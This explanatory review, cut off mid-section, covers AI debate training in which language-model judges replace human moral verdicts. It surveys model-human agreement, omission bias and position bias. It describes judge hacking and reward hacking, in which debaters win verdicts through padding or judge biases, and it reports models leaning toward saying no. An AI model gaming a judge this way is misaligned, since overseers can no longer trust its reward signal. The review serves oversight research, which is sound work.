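# Language-model judges in place of human moral verdicts when training AI debaters

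## Debate training and why a model takes the judge's place

Debate training is a method for training language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on questions whose answers are hard to check. Two models, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question. A judge reads the transcript and gives a verdict by naming the winner. A training program then adjusts the debaters to make arguments like the winning one more likely, and repeats the process many thousands of times with new questions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

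The judge in that proposal is a person. In practice, another language model, called a model judge, usually judges the debates because training needs verdicts far faster than people can give them. Researchers can check a model judge fairly easily in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. Checking is harder when the verdict they want is the one people would give, as in a debate about whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence to warn the patient's partner of an infection.

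### The game and the hope behind it

The 2018 rules fit in a few lines:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads everything and picks the winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where the judge should go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which is ahead at first because it sounds warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow each step without knowing anything about passport offices beforehand, and the debaters do not have to list every consideration. If both are strong players, each picks the line of argument most likely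 to win, so one short exchange is evidence about how the others would have gone. After training, the debate can be skipped, and users simply get the answer that a debater gives before the arguments begin.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater who defends a falsehood will usually face an objection it cannot answer, and honesty becomes the best way to win. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question that needs a separate answer for each kind of task and judge.

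Irving and colleagues have a mathematical argument for why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose a judge, H, can check simple claims quickly. Working alone, the judge can settle a question q only if H can check it directly, written H(q). If one model supplies a supporting argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x that satisfies H". With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that the first debater wins only if some argument x holds up against every possible reply y. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. When the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it only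 as an analogy.

The formula is also useful for moral questions because it shows that the standard for a good answer comes only from H. If a different judge replaces H, the winning strategy is whatever satisfies that judge.

The one experiment in the 2018 paper already used a machine as the judge. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and revealed it one pixel at a time to an image classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and chose the honest player's digit 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a liar took turns picking the six pixels. This result is encouraging, but it may not extend to moral questions, because a digit has a correct label and the classifier has no moral opinions.

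People do have biases, and Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, made this central to their case for studying human judges. They describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when a debater points out the bias may reach fairer verdicts than they would unaided. If the judge instead welcomes statements that flatter the bias, debaters will learn to supply them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and does harm below it, but they admitted that this was intuition. They proposed experiments in which people play both debaters and the judge, so that psychologists could learn who judges well, and whether training or group discussion helps, before the AI debaters were ready.

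### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning uses verdicts to train better debaters. A model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. When the reward comes from another AI model instead of people, researchers call it AI feedback. *The Oversight Game* (2025) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which written principles replace continuous human judgment.

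*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes debate training on competition-style mathematics. One debater, Alice, writes a solution, and the other, Bob, writes a critique. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice wins, repeating this judgment eight times on the same debate. If six of the eight verdicts go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The same model plays both debaters, with different prompts, and learns from both roles.

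Apart from penalties for format and excess length, this reward is outcome-based, meaning that it depends only on who wins the verdict. A careful argument and a bluff earn the same average reward if they persuade the judge equally often. The judge is also frozen, so its weights (the numbers that training would adjust) stay fixed while the debaters change. Irving and colleagues had a good reason to hold their classifier fixed too, because training the judge alongside the debaters would require knowing the right answers, and debate is meant to work without them. However, a frozen judge's mistakes remain throughout training, and the debaters get hundreds of thousands of tries at finding them.

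### Variants of the game

Debates differ in who picks the sides. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, so neither has to lie. Many experiments instead assign the sides, which guarantees a disagreement and lets researchers count how often the debater with the correct answer wins. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a typical case: after a detective story, one debater accuses the real culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect, in six speeches. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes "open debate," in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent argues for the other answer.

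On moral questions, it matters a good deal whether debaters are assigned sides or choose their own. Debaters with assigned sides can learn from the reward only how to argue for the answer they are given, while those who choose also learn which moral answer to give.

Debate formats also differ in whether debaters write each round simultaneously or take turns. When they take turns, nobody can answer the last speaker's final point.

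Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer with no opponent, often while the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three earlier studies, with human and model judges, in which judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found the same across nine sets of questions with known answers. When their consultant could choose its own answer, it convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Debate did better in that setting, but consultancy is a weak baseline. When debaters and judge had the same information, debate gave the judge little or no advantage over answering alone. These experiments involved no training, so they only show how debate performs before training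 begins.

### Why people rarely judge

Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps with 250 debates in each, and a person needs ten minutes to read and judge each debate. These figures, which are illustrative and don't come from an actual run, imply 250,000 verdicts and about 41,700 hours of work, or 21 years for one full-time judge. At 20 dollars an hour, the judging would cost around 830,000 dollars. Having five people judge each debate, to see how opinion divides, would take more than a century of full-time work. Ten minutes is plausible because Irving and Askell asked judges to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes on a sample debate capped at 3,000 words.

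A rich company could pay for this once. The single-reader version would take a week with 250 people working day and night, and Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of millions of short human interactions to align an advanced system. But the company would need new verdicts repeatedly, because debaters change as they train and verdicts on their earlier arguments are a poor guide to later ones. Every failed run or reworded prompt would also require a new set.

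Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem. They suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, letting it judge most debates, and measuring how well it matches people by showing the same debates to both. The plan is sensible, but the comparison with people is the part most easily dropped in current practice. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used general-purpose language models as "stand-ins for human judges" to save money and work faster. A few months later, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that the models were not very good at judging debates, and that the team was training them to be better proxies for people. The judge in the 2026 mathematics runs was nonetheless a publicly available model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. This is defensible for mathematics, because researchers can detect the judge's errors by comparing its verdicts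 with a reference answer, whether or not people would make the same errors.

By then the model judge was part of the plan, not just a research convenience. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind's oversight team spends most of its effort on debate experiments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the team's reasons for using a model judge. Many tasks are "fuzzy", meaning no program can check success; their examples include writing quality and taste in subjective judgments. A single attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens (word fragments), too many for a person to read at the speed training requires. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of AI systems to supply the reward for training the next, while people design the debate rules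 and audit the results.

These reasons fit moral debates unevenly. Fuzziness is a reason to have some judge, but it does not favour a model over a person. Length is a strong reason to use a model judge when an agent has spent a day writing software, but a weak one for a two-page exchange about medical confidentiality. The number of verdicts that training requires is a reason that does apply to moral debates. Ye and Benton (2026) describe the same shortage of human feedback in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. In their fuzzy domains, experts can still give good feedback, but only on a small number of outputs, so the training itself runs on a proxy. Some plans still use human judges. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), people read the debate, or some output from it, and decide who is right.

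### Moral questions have no answer key

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues kept the reference answers out of debate training and used them only to measure how often the judge was right. Nobody has a reference answer for the doctor's dilemma, and Irving and Askell point out that without an independent source of truth there is no way to measure whether a debate reached the correct answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro and colleagues (2025) ran debates on subjective questions, so they could not report judge accuracy. They also warn that a model judge probably reproduces human judgment less well in subjective domains, where verdicts depend heavily on the judge's prior beliefs.

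Researchers can partly check a judge's moral verdicts. Irving and Askell mention a well-known experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, under names that sounded either white or African American. Nobody could say which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it. A test like this can reveal that a judge is inconsistent, but it can't settle whether the doctor should speak.

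That leaves people as the standard. A human moral verdict is what people decide on the same moral question after the same debate, and it can be one person's answer, a majority or a spread of answers. The choice affects the reward. Suppose 60 of 100 readers side with the doctor and 40 with the patient. A model judge that reproduced the spread would give the doctor's side a reward of about 0.6. One that reproduced the majority would give it a reward of 1 every time, and the 40 verdicts for the patient would have no effect on the debaters' training.

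The words "after the same debate" also matter, because a model that agrees with people about a question alone may still disagree with them once both have read the arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference described in its title for questions with known answers.

A model that agrees with people may still be wrong. Irving and Askell distinguish "actions that humans consider good" from actions that are good in some objective sense, and note that the objective sense, if there is one, is not yet available as a target for training. A model's verdict can differ from the human verdict, and the human verdict can differ from what is morally right. Irving and colleagues were considering the second gap in 2018 when they asked whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. A perfect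 stand-in for human judges would copy a majority's prejudice, so a model that overruled it might be right but would be a bad stand-in. Whether a model can take the judge's place depends on the first gap, which researchers can measure by showing the model and people the same debates, without settling what is morally right.

Two kinds of bias can cause that gap. Presentation bias is a tendency to favour a side because of how its case is presented. It includes position bias (favouring a side because of where or when it appears, for example because it speaks last), verbosity bias (favouring longer text when the extra length adds nothing) and self-preference (favouring text by the judge itself or by similar models more than its quality warrants). Moral leaning is a tendency to favour certain moral answers whatever the debaters argue, such as always protecting a patient's secret. Human readers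 have both kinds of bias, so the gap depends on where the model's biases differ from theirs.

Training rewards debaters for finding differences between the model judge's verdicts and human ones. Judge hacking means winning verdicts through features that do not improve the argument, such as padding for a judge that favours longer arguments. Overoptimisation means training so hard on a stand-in measure that the thing it stands for gets worse. In debate, this happens when the debaters' arguments win more often with the model judge as training continues, but human readers find them less convincing.

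## How closely model moral verdicts match human ones

A model judge's moral verdicts can differ from people's even before a debater tries to persuade it. Most research on this difference compares models' and people's answers to the same moral questions, with no debate or training.

A model's moral verdicts can match human ones in three ways. The model may give the answer that most people give (the majority label). When asked many times, it may divide its answers in the same proportions as people do (the spread). Or it may base its answers on the same reasons. Current models match the majority label well and the spread much less well, while the evidence on reasons is mixed.

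### Matching the majority

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) took 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral test questions, with 100 from each of five areas: commonsense morality, duties, justice, welfare and character. A typical task is to judge whether an act is wrong or an excuse is reasonable. Three people from a pool of five labelled each item, as did seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. Pairs of human annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time.

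The two percentages measure different kinds of agreement, one between a model and a majority and the other between two individuals, so they don't show that these models are as reliable as a person. With three annotators and two possible labels, 88.1% agreement between pairs implies that about 18% of items split two to one, so the average annotator was in the majority about 94% of the time. This slightly overstates the annotators' reliability, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. The models still come close to that figure. However, the majority is only two or three people out of five, all with a broadly Central European background.

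It is unclear whether more capable models match people better. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared 52 models' answers with people's answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The larger models' answers were fairly close to people's, but updates to a model did not always bring it closer. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite trend on a test that sorts moral concerns into a few basic types. More advanced models from every major provider were further from the human baseline. Its author calls the result preliminary because the samples were small.

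Instead of a general-purpose judge, debate trainers could use a model trained specifically to predict human moral judgments. Delphi is the best-known attempt. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), its developers trained it on 1.75 million such judgments, mostly from educated American crowd workers, and many people found its answers intuitive. Such a judge would still stand in for the people who supplied its data, and they may not be the people whose verdicts the trainers want.

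### Matching the spread

A majority label is the same whether the answers split 51–49 or are unanimous. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a growing body of research arguing that majority labels discard meaningful information and that researchers should keep the whole distribution of answers.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured how well models reproduce that distribution on real dilemmas. They collected posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers say whether they were in the wrong. Models train on Reddit, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral story, and kept only the stories that it never recognised as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma on average. They then put each dilemma to a model as many times as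 people had judged it, and calculated a gap:

Δ = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that were "acceptable"|

The GPT models had the smallest average gap of any single models, at about 0.25, followed by the Claude models at about 0.28. Both were close to people on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models' gap rose to about 0.34, which is larger than random answers would have produced. If people split 50–50, a gap of 0.34 means the model gives one answer 84% of the time. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often settled on a single answer in these cases, usually "acceptable".

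These models are now old, and forum commenters are a self-selected group who can read one another's replies, so the size of the gap may differ for newer models or other readers. But later work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away or is easy to fix.

Russo and colleagues tried to improve the results by asking the model to answer as different people. They assigned an age and gender to each answer, but the results were slightly worse than those of the plain GPT models. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) suggests why. When researchers assigned personas to models and asked them moral questions, the persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. One small model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same answer to 17 of 131 moral items whichever persona it had.

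Another fix is to pool several models. In Russo and colleagues' study, this reduced the average gap to 0.22, but the gap was still about 0.3 on the most divided dilemmas. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measure a panel of models by how many randomly chosen people it would take to estimate the human spread equally well. If one person's answer gives an average squared error of J, using m people reduces the error to J/m, so a panel with an error of E is worth J/E people. Their 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people, and they project that adding more models of the same kind would never take the figure above four, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. The tasks were about how one sentence bears on another, so the numbers do not transfer directly to moral questions.

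Russo and colleagues report that prompting models with the values people tend to mention on each topic improved alignment by 64.3%. This method still requires human answers on similar dilemmas, so it reduces the need for human data but doesn't remove it.

There is also some evidence that models can identify questions that divide people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" instead of choosing a side. They gave that answer on the same kinds of question that split the human annotators, and for most models the most common disagreement was the model giving it where a person had chosen a side. The questions were about legal philosophy, and each had only three annotators. If the finding holds for moral dilemmas, part of the spread lost in model verdicts comes from making the model choose. A debate judge has to choose, because the reward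 depends on it naming a winner.

### A dilemma that splits people 55 to 45

Suppose 100 people read a debate about whether a doctor may warn a patient's partner of an infection. Fifty-five side with the doctor and 45 with the patient. A model judge reads the same debate many times and sides with the doctor in 95% of its verdicts.

On the majority label, the match is perfect. The judge even does well on a stricter test, which is how often it agrees with a randomly chosen reader:

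0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.545

When readers split 55% to 45%, two chosen at random agree only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). The model's verdicts match readers' verdicts more often than readers' verdicts match each other, because the model is so one-sided. Always giving the majority's answer produces the highest agreement with individuals from a divided group, so a high agreement rate can't show that a judge has preserved the division.

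The loss appears when the same judge also gives the doctor 95% of its verdicts in a second debate, where 95 of 100 readers agree with the judge.

| | Readers split 55–45 | Readers split 95–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice | Doctor | Doctor |
| Model's usual verdict | Doctor | Doctor |
| Doctor's side: average reward from the model | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Doctor's side: average reward from a judge that copies the spread | 0.55 | 0.95 |

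The model's reward is the same in both debates, so neither a person nor a training algorithm could tell from it that one question splits people almost evenly and the other hardly divides them. In the divided case, the debater arguing for the patient earns 0.05 on average, although 45% of readers would have sided with it.

Asking the judge several times does not help much. With eight verdicts per debate, as in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics runs, the doctor's side would win at least seven about 94% of the time. By Li and colleagues' measure, even an unlimited number of verdicts from this judge would estimate the 55–45 split only about as well as asking one and a half people (J is 0.495 and E is 0.32).

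The model's near-certainty doesn't show how close the question is among human readers. If six of them changed their minds, the majority would reverse. This may not matter to someone who only wants the more popular answer, since the doctor's side does have more support and a decision has to go one way.

Splits like this are common when researchers look for hard cases. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a survey in which people judged deliberately ambiguous scenarios and chose the rule-breaking option 56.8% of the time on average. They answered from immediate intuition, and they chose that option more often when details about relationships, emotions or consequences were added.

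### Resting on the same reasons

Machidon and colleagues also asked people and models to choose their reasons from fixed lists. For commonsense items, the list had ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises, and respondents could choose several. The researchers scored the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one of them chose. If one chooses harm and disrespect and the other chooses only harm, the overlap is 0.5. Where respondents chose a single reason, the score is how often they chose the same one.

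| Reasons compared | Between people | Between people and models | Among the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense items | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, duty items | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Main verdict on an excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason given, justice items | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

An overlap of 0.235 is only slightly lower than the overlap among people. The first two columns differ by 0.03 to about 0.1. The similarity among the leading models is more striking. Replacing a varied group of people with any of these models, or with all three, would narrow the range of reasons behind the verdicts.

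The models' reasons also differ from people's in a consistent direction. In one item, the question "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" is answered with the excuse "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on how to pay a toll, but every model labelled it morally wrong. Across the duty items, people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. People also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle on these items, and models cited it much less.

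None of this affects the label on the toll-booth item, but it could matter in a debate, where the judge has to weigh the debaters' reasons. If one debater argues that theft is wrong and another that the excuse misses the point, a model judge whose reasoning centers on theft may respond differently from a person who thinks about the toll. Machidon and colleagues did not test this, and they caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

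Russo and colleagues also found that models drew on a narrower range of values than people did when explaining their verdicts. They used a model to extract values from both sets of explanations and sorted these values into 60 types. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, so the models mostly mentioned the values that people mention most. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

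Some of that difference is unsurprising, since thousands of commenters will use a wider vocabulary than ten models. But Russo and colleagues also compared equal numbers of answers to each dilemma. They scored diversity from 0, when every mention is of the same value, to 1, when mentions are evenly spread across values. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46, and the difference was larger on dilemmas people disagreed about.

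Language models can agree with people's moral judgments while attributing different motives to the person judged. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), people and models rated the character of someone who either stayed silent or reported wrongdoing in one of several ways. The models' average ratings for the four conditions correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95, although a high correlation is easy to get with only four averages. Both people and models rated those who reported as more motivated by duty than those who stayed silent. The models also rated them as much more motivated by a wish to help others, whereas people's ratings of this motive hardly differed between the two groups.

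### The case for the models

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that researchers have underrated models by giving them a harder task than they gave people. Their example is MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. Models wrote free-form analyses instead of lists, and typically covered 60% to 75% of the points. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write lists for 100 of the dilemmas, those lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. The same models' analyses had scored between 68.2 and 71.9.

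Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' points broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. After models rewrote those points in more general terms, the average score for the original analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The models' lists contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers' lists, even on dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers.

This is good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a dilemma, so a model judge should usually recognise a relevant point when a debater makes it. It is weaker evidence that model verdicts match human ones. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points, so the test may not be very demanding. Models also did the grading and rewriting, and many of their extra points were advice about reasoning well, such as separating facts from assumptions. Most importantly, two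 judges can recognise the same considerations and still weigh them differently. Zhu and Lazar accept that their lists do not test whether a model's final recommendation follows from its reasoning.

People also tend to like moral advice from models. Zhu and Lazar cite Dillion and colleagues (2025), who found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites work by Aharoni and colleagues in which people rated model advice on real dilemmas above that of professional ethicists. These ratings count against the idea that people find models' moral thinking alien. But a reader may admire advice because it is well written and still disagree with its conclusion, which is the only part debate training uses.

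### Moral leanings

A model judge with a moral leaning favours the same kind of answer each time, so its disagreements with people do not cancel out over many debates the way random ones partly would. The leaning also affects which side a debater can win with more easily.

The best evidence that models' moral verdicts differ from people's concerns omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models show this bias more strongly than people do. Its first study compared four models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The study used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden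 biases in AI’s moral advice*). The models favoured inaction in the dilemmas more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, replicated the result, the second using everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

The models were also more altruistic than people in the group problems, but only when altruism meant not acting. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or not. Models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

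Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, criticise this work on five grounds:

- It covers only conflicts between good consequences and moral rules.
- It uses only 13 paired dilemmas.
- It takes them from earlier human studies, without a repeatable way of choosing them.
- It tests few families of models.
- It does not try to reduce the bias.

The complaint about range is fair to the first study but overlooks the Reddit dilemmas in the third.

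Lee and colleagues' own test has 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can kill it to end its suffering. The friend waits for the driver's instruction in the first version, but in the second will kill the deer unless the driver objects. If the driver does nothing, the deer stays alive in the first version and dies in the second. A model that prefers one outcome should therefore act in only one version, and a model that does nothing in both shows omission bias.

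Across the eight main and five additional models that Lee and colleagues tested, rates of inaction in both versions ranged from 6.0% for GPT-4o to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 17.9%. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a rate of 49.1%, compared with 11.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. These rates are for deliberately hard scenarios. To choose them, the researchers had a model answer from five ethical perspectives and kept the scenarios where the perspectives clashed. On a random sample from the full set of scenarios, the eight main models averaged about 17%, compared with 30% on the hard ones.

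The test has two weaknesses as evidence about model judges. It has no human participants, so it can't show whether a rate of 18% is higher or lower than people's. Doing nothing also always corresponds to answering "no", so a model that tends to say "no" whatever the question would look as if it preferred inaction. Cheung and colleagues found that most models have that tendency. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) attributes it to how researchers put the question. The claim that models exaggerate a human bias therefore still rests mainly on Cheung and colleagues' comparison, which used models from 2024.

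Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias with different prompts. Asking models to think step by step cut its average rate from 30.0% to 14.0%, but the share of cases where models acted in both versions rose from 6.2% to 14.3%, so some of the bias had only changed direction. Asking models for a tentative answer and then for the best case against it raised the rate to 40.4%. That is a little worrying for debate, which also relies on opposing arguments, though a debate judge reads both sides before answering and the arguments come from someone else.

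Other leanings depend on who is involved. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) presents models with the same Reddit conflict four times, changing only the genders of the two people. Some verdicts change with the genders, in a pattern named after the human tendency to see women more favourably. As in the résumé experiment, the inconsistency can be detected without knowing which verdict is correct.

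Some of these leanings may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 and found a strong omission bias in the chatbot version, but not in the version without chatbot training or in Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. The study covered only one family of models, but the result matters for the choice of judge because the general-purpose models that researchers use as judges have usually had chatbot training.

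## Effects of speaking order and question wording on the verdict

A model judge's verdict can change when only the order of the arguments or the wording of the question changes. For example, if a judge sides with the doctor when the doctor's case comes first and with the patient when the patient's case comes first, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong.

### Measuring position bias

The standard test shows a judge the same two texts twice, once in each order. A judge that has to name a winner shows a consistent preference if it picks the same text both times. The flip rate is the share of pairs where it picks the same position both times, and so a different text each time.

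Some flips are due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Repeating the prompt unchanged shows how many flips happen this way. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) did this with models that judge edited images. One of them, Qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap but only 10.5% after a repeat.

A very high flip rate is evidence that position affects the verdict even without that control, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains. A judge that ignores position and picks a given text with probability r each time reverses its verdict with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at most 50%. A judge that considers only position and picks the first text with probability q reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. A Gemma model in that study reversed 78.8% of the time, about the rate expected from a judge that ignores the content and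 picks the first text 88% of the time.

Repeating the same prompt is not enough to reveal position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers about 541,000 judgments, found two judges in commercial use that were highly consistent across repeats but had severe position bias. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics runs, the judge gave eight verdicts on each debate. If all eight matched, the reason could be a strong argument or the judge's strong preference for one position.

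### How often current judges flip

In LechMazur's position bias benchmark (2026), models compared two lightly edited versions of the same story. When the order was swapped, the median model changed its choice on 45% of the pairs where it gave a decisive answer. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists the best score among 27 models. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare summaries of Guardian science articles, after making the summaries nearly equal in length. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three models on 1,120 pairs of answers.

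| Texts compared | Lowest flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two edits of one story | 19.8% (MiMo V2 Pro) | 66% (GPT-5.4) |
| Two summaries of one article | 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) | 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Two answers to one question | 25.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 76.2% (Llama 3 8B) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the mathematics debates. The table also shows that a newer or more capable model is not necessarily a more consistent judge.

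These rates are high partly because the texts are so similar. Shi, Ma and colleagues found in *Judging the Judges* (2024) that position bias depends strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers. A debate with one clearly better side should therefore produce fewer flips. But moral dilemmas are often hard because both sides have a good case, so the high rates may be more relevant to them.

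Soumik (2026), in a paper also called *Judging the Judges*, by contrast calls position bias negligible. Five judges scored 0.04 or less on a scale where 1 means always picking the same position. However, the test is weak because the two texts in each pair were identical and the judges could declare a tie, so a judge only had to notice that the texts matched. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), a DeepSeek judge declared a tie 95.8% of the time when comparing a text with itself, but still leaned toward the second position when the texts differed.

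Judges also differ in which position they favour. The models in LechMazur's benchmark picked the first story 63% of the time on average. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases where Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of two summaries. The model picked whichever summary came second in 794 of these cases, and whichever came first in only one.

A judge's preference for the first or second position can reverse when the prompt's layout changes. In Zarei and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3.1 usually favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when the article came after them. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article. A correction for position bias worked out on one prompt could therefore make the bias worse on another.

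Some evidence comes from actual debates, though these were on factual questions and involved no training. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges read the same debates with the speeches in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct answer 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. The researchers detected no such effect in Claude Sonnet 4. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports that speaking order affects human judges too.

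### What a yes or no combines

Question wording is a separate problem. Cheung and colleagues found that most models tend to say "no", even to opposite questions such as whether they approve of an act and whether they oppose it. Huang (2026) set out to explain why in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The bias could come from any of the three things that a yes-or-no answer combines: a verdict that affirms or rejects what the question proposes, the word "yes" or "no", and the position of that word in the list of options.

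Huang used 20 moral dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. In each, one option produces the better outcome by breaking a moral rule or harming someone, and the other keeps to the rule. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered, several with different amounts of reasoning, which made 23 configurations. Each of the 1.35 million trials was a new conversation with a single question. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer two about a vet.

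The study's basic unit is the flip pair, two questions that pose the same decision but differ in one feature of the answer format. For example, "Do you approve of this act?" and "Do you oppose this act?" form a flip pair. A model that supports the act should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the outcome-focused course when "yes" is the supporting answer, and p₋ the probability when "no" is the supporting answer. Huang then calculates:

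z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first number, z, estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against the course) to +1 (always for it). The second, b, measures the pull of the answer format. Suppose a model says "yes" to the approve question 80% of the time and "no" to the oppose question 50% of the time. Then:

z = 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3

b = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

The stance of 0.3 means the model supports the course in 65% of its answers overall. The pull of 0.3 means it says "yes" more often than its stance warrants. A model with the same stance and no pull would support the course 65% of the time on both questions. The stance z and the pull b are equal here by coincidence. If the probabilities of supporting the course on the two questions were 0.9 and 0.4, the stance would still be 0.3 but the pull would be 0.5.

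Huang asked every question twice, once with "yes" listed first and once with "no" listed first, to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Averaging the two b values cancels the effect of position and leaves the effect of the word. Half the difference between them is the effect of position.

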